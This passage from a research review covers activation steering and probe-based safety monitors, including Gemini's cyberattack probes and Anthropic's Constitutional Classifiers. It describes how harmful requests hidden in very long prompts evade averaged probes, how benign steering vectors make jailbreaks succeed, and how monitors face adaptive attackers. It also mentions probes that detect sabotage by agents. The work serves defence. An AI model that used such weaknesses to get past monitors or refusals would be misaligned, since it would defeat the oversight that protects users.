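The researchers tested DSAS on reducing toxic language, training each probe on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. They compared methods at steering strengths that left the model's ordinary performance almost intact. On Qwen 2.5 7B, plain steering lowered the toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, while DSAS lowered it to 9.8%, CAST to 11.1% and AlphaSteer to 16.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 4.5% with plain steering, 3.5% with DSAS and 14.1% with CAST.

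In a harmless demonstration of this selectivity, a model was steered away from the subject of bananas. When the prompt began a story about an old man who lived in the forest, one steering method without DSAS made the model continue with a passage about computer code. With DSAS added, the model continued the story. When the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the same method with DSAS made the model write about cheese.

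Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues state that their method assumes linear separability. If that assumption is wrong, the failure should be fairly mild, since a probe that can't tell the classes apart gives probabilities near 0.5, and every token then gets about half the full steering, as in plain steering at reduced strength. A probe that is confidently wrong, as many were on unfamiliar datasets, would do more damage. Training also differs from use, because the probes are trained on averages over whole sentences but then classify single tokens.

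### Deciding from nearby examples

All of these gates rely on a roughly straight boundary. K-CAST, introduced by Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, does not. It was designed to improve logical reasoning rather than safety. Models tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Steering in one direction made models more accurate on valid arguments and the opposite direction helped on invalid ones, so the right direction depended on the argument.

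K-CAST stores the activations of labelled training arguments. For a new argument, it finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and steers according to the majority label. This requires only that similar activations usually have the same label. If it compared activations by distance rather than cosine similarity, it could correctly classify the earlier four-prompt example, which no linear probe can.

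The results depended on the model. On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 77.8% without steering, 81.0% with a version of CAST adapted to this task, and 92.6% with K-CAST. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 85.3%, 85.9% and 85.3%, so looking at neighbours did not improve accuracy, possibly because the single condition vectors already captured the useful information in Qwen's activations.

The Llama result is less surprising given that the gate must classify the argument as valid or invalid to choose the direction, which is the same task the model was given. If steering mainly makes the model more likely to answer "valid" or "invalid", the 92.6% largely measures the gate's accuracy. The result shows that Llama's activations contained the answer even when the model got it wrong, and that using nearby examples recovered more of this information than using a single vector.

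The method's main weakness for safety would be unfamiliar prompts. Valentino and colleagues generated their training and test arguments from the same set of logical templates, so every test argument closely resembled some of the stored examples. A new kind of jailbreak might not resemble any of them, and even its nearest neighbours could be far away.

### How a benign push can weaken refusals

Even a perfect gate leaves the question of what else the push changes. Suppose a developer steers a model for some harmless purpose, such as a friendlier tone, using a vector v. If a harm probe gives the original activation x the score w·x + b, the new score is

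w·(x + αv) + b = (w·x + b) + α(w·v).

Adding αv to every prompt's activations moves every harm score by the same amount, α(w·v). In the earlier two-coordinate example, w was (0.6, 0.8) and "How can I kill a person?" scored 1.7. If v is (0, −1) and α is 2.5, the score falls by 2.0 to −0.3, and the probe classifies the request as harmless. The AUC stays the same, but the old threshold no longer works. If the model's refusals depend on a similar sum, they will weaken too.

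A developer can prevent the shift at the steered layer by making v perpendicular to w. However, Park, Jeong and colleagues found that later layers can turn a perpendicular push into a change along the harm direction.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested whether steering for benign purposes makes models easier to jailbreak. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and steered each model on every prompt for one of two purposes:

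- **Fewer needless refusals.** The vector came from 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions with refusing and helpful openings. It reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma.
- **Output in JSON, a structured data format.** The vector was the average difference between prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON. It raised the share of valid output by 6 to 13 percentage points.

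Both vectors also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests from HarmBench, which a developer who checked only these favorable figures would miss. The effect grew when an automated attacker could keep rewording its requests, and in some cases the attacker's success rate reached nearly 99%. The attacker saw only the model's replies and had no control over the steering.

The result for the first vector is expected from Arditi and colleagues' work, because the vector is CAST's refusal vector with the sign reversed. Its training data contain nothing harmful, but a developer who adds it is still subtracting refusal from every prompt. The JSON vector is more worrying because it has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues argue that both vectors move harmful prompts' activations towards those of harmless prompts and make the model less likely to begin with a refusal.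 The JSON vector plausibly has the second effect because it makes the model begin its reply with a bracket instead of a word like "Sorry".

Applying the JSON vector only to prompts that ask for JSON would protect most traffic, but it would not stop an attacker, who can also ask for JSON.

### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods. They then tested everything that they had not meant to change, on 17 datasets that cover subjects such as sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

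√(average of (steered score − original score)²),

taken over the datasets outside the target. If steering changes three other scores by +3, −4 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means that an accidental improvement counts as a side effect.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models. This matters because researchers often check for side effects by testing knowledge and reasoning, the abilities that steering disturbs least. Arditi and colleagues' ablation, for example, left most such scores almost unchanged. When Siu and colleagues steered models to answer harmful requests, the models also became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations.

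Some side effects varied unpredictably between models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the given text made Gemma 2 2B more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning. Such shifts were largest when the researchers did not check how much the steering disturbed the model's predictions on Alpaca prompts.

The ratio of intended effect to side effects also varied with the behaviour being steered. For making models answer harmful requests, the best method had a ratio between 6 and 9. For reducing hallucination, the ratio was below 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. Four of those ratios, all for Gemma 2 2B, were negative because steering made hallucination worse. A single direction may suit refusal unusually well, so the success of refusal steering is weak evidence of how cleanly other behaviours can be changed.

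Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which should reduce side effects by leaving most prompts alone, but in Llama-3.1-8B the side effects remained severe. When they steered the model conditionally to reduce hallucination, it became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgement. The gate may have selected prompts from the other datasets by mistake, as CAST's seems to have done with mathematics. A better gate would fix that, but it would not change how steering affects the prompts the gate is meant to select.

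## Activation probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of activation probes in their products. Both use the probes to monitor traffic rather than steer the model, so the probes need only the first three conditions for a clean representation. The tests on held-out datasets showed that even those conditions hold imperfectly, so the systems have to work even when the probes miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones.

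### A cheap filter

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how well probes work on their own. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test examples came from six outside datasets. The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

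Real traffic may be even harder to classify, because the researchers discarded test examples that GPT-4o rated as borderline or was unsure about. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false positives directly affect users. But a probe takes about a million times less compute to run than the language models, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The researchers therefore suggest scoring every conversation with a probe and passing those with the least certain scores to a language model. With this arrangement, running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama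 classifier on only 40% of the conversations matched its performance on all of them.

They also compared ways to combine token scores into one score. Probes that used only the last token consistently did badly, while those that averaged over the whole conversation did well, presumably because the evidence of high stakes is spread across it. Averaging works less well when the evidence is a small part of a very long prompt.

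### Long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and read only the user's side of the exchange, before the model replies.

Cyberattacks are a difficult category because the harmful requests closely resemble useful ones. A programmer may ask for help finding security flaws in code, and a student may ask how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Ordinary programming questions are also somewhat similar, and far more common. A probe that had learned only to recognise security topics would flag requests from many of the people who defend systems.

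The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers embedded harmful requests in large collections of harmless code. The simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

A probe that averages its scores over every token in a prompt can miss a harmful request when the prompt is long. Suppose the request contains 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is about −1, so the probe does not flag it.

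An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. After a small network has processed each token's activation into a vector y, the score is

Σ exp(q·y) (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y),

where the sums run over all tokens, q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines its score. (A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.) If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the short prompt scores almost 4. The long prompt still scores about −0.7, because 900,000 small weights add up to more than 50 large ones. The real attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

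A MultiMax probe takes each head's highest value of v·y across all tokens and adds these values together. The harmless code in the example no longer dilutes the signal, so the score is 4 at any length. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million did so, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance. One MultiMax probe missed almost none of the long attacks but flagged 8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

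Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. With equal weights, one accidental score of 4 among nine tokens at −1 gives an average of −0.5, which is below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 still average 4. The table compares this design with the others and with two Gemini models asked to classify the prompt. All figures are percentages.

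| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
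| Attention probe with long training prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 |

The weighted error also includes known jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without changing its design, so the activations must already have contained the information it needed. But the activations for long prompts don't fit in the memory of the training chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe performed nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

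The linear probe might have done better with different training. On 12 other datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a logistic regression from earlier work, and they think they had tuned the training for larger probes. Better tuning would probably help with short prompts but couldn't do much about the dilution, which also made the attention probe fail.

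Harmful conversations were also difficult to detect when their purpose became clear only over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these, while Flash missed 14%.

### Adding a language model behind the probe

Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but Gemini Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error in the paper's main results. The ranking depends on the weights, partly because researchers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit them, whereas the Gemini models only answer yes or no. In an earlier version of the metric, which counted missed attacks one fifth as much, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

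A developer can use the probe and Flash together. In the combined system, the probe classifies prompts that score below one threshold as harmless and those that score above a second, higher threshold as attacks. Flash classifies the prompts in between. This system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

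The error rose again when Flash received more than the optimal number of prompts, so the probe must correctly classify some prompts that Flash gets wrong. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model made different kinds of errors, so combining them could help even when the language model was weaker.

Google has since added probes for detecting cyberattacks to public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment.

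### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's probes also read the model's response. A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model has written anything, but it can't use evidence that appears later, such as the harm signal that Chua and colleagues found returning in the replies of jailbroken models. But a monitor that reads the response has to decide at every token whether to act, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm, and the user may have seen part of the reply by the time it stops the model.

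The probes are part of a system called Constitutional Classifiers, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system is named after the written rules, or "constitution", that the company uses to generate training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the newer version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

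Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, which creates a problem for a probe that scores every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The opening then has the label "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards giving it a 50% probability of harm.

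Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight each position's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = Σ w(t) × L(t), with w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)).

Here z(t) is the averaged score at token t, L(t) is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at that token, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. High-scoring positions therefore dominate the loss.

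For example, suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −2 and 3. The usual losses at those points are 4.02, 2.13 and 0.05, which average 2.06, mostly because of the harmless opening. Weighting them by 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992 instead gives a loss of only 0.07. If the whole exchange is harmless, the same scores give a weighted loss of 3.03, because nearly all the weight falls on the confident false alarm at the end. Training therefore penalises the probe very little for low scores before evidence of harm appears, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

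In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. The probe also reads every layer at once, unlike most probes in research. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier defences, using fewer layers or leaving out the averaging or the weighting let more attacks succeed.

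With all these features, the probe did better than one separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Some of its signal probably came from the subject matter, which is the familiar problem with the third condition.

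### Escalating instead of refusing

In the production system, the probe never refuses anything by itself. It scores every exchange as Claude writes, and if the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For instance, if the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −4, the final score is −0.7. The probe's score still counts because its errors differ more from the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors differ from each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging two separate classifiers.

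For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. The "exchange classifier" in the table is a single language model that reads both the prompt and the reply.

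| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and about one-eighth of that of the two-stage system without a probe. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Even a probe that reads all layers needs little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

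The probe's effect on refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the previous generation in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that generation, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The two-stage system without a probe also refused slightly less than the one with a probe. These rates come from different periods and models, so the small differences may mean little. Still, the rates suggest that most of the drop from 0.38% came from something other than the probe.

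Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the system. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No participant found a method that answered all eight at that level of detail.

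That is a strong result for a system that uses so little compute, but one discovery is too little evidence to rank it above the two-stage system without a probe. At that system's rate of 0.0088 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that adding a probe reduced compute without an obvious loss of protection.

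### Why a first stage can be less accurate

A two-stage system can work with classes that overlap too much for a probe alone to separate. Under the earlier model of two normal distributions, a probe needs a d′ of about 4.9 to catch 95% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the probe can escalate 5.5% of harmless exchanges to a second classifier, a d′ of about 3.2 is enough. The second classifier then has to clear more than 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives to bring the false-positive rate back down to 0.05%.

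The first stage needn't represent harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has described a two-stage system whose first classifier determines only whether the content is about biology. A probe that couldn't distinguish dangerous chemistry from chemistry homework would be a poor basis for refusals, but it could still be a good first stage if it escalated nearly all the dangerous requests. The second classifier would use some computing time to check the homework and then let it through.

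The second stage never receives the harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, so improving the second stage cannot recover them. In Google's design, an attention probe that confidently scored long attacks as harmless would prevent them from reaching Flash. Developers therefore have to check for kinds of prompt on which the first stage fails almost completely. An average over all traffic could hide such failures, some of which appeared in the leave-one-dataset-out tests.

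Direct steering has no second check to correct mistakes such as CAST's refusals of mathematics problems, and it depends on the change to the model's activations having the intended effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of false statements, found that probes could flag likely errors before a model began its answer, but steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. The model's confidence in its output usually detected errors at least as well as the probe, so the probe was mainly useful when a warning had to come before any text.

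Developers can also make false positives less disruptive by changing how the system responds to flagged requests. When the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 flag a request, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. A user whose harmless request triggers the classifiers gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one of several protections, along with access restrictions, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

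### Newer uses and remaining limits

Researchers are also trying probes on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) found that probes for sabotage outperformed every text monitor that read only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. The probes didn't need the agent's written reasoning. But such a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs about what it is doing, which is the limit the Fanatic experiment was designed to explore. The paper also warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

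Adaptive attackers can also target activation monitors, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a good AUC on stored examples doesn't establish that an alarm will work in operation. It cites one earlier study in which a detector with an AUC of 0.998 did not necessarily identify malicious content, and another in which acting on the output of a detector with an AUC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful at its tasks. A monitor can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. Tsatsos found that a probe's threshold can drift even when its ranking holds, so before each release a developer would need to recheck how much traffic the probe escalates.
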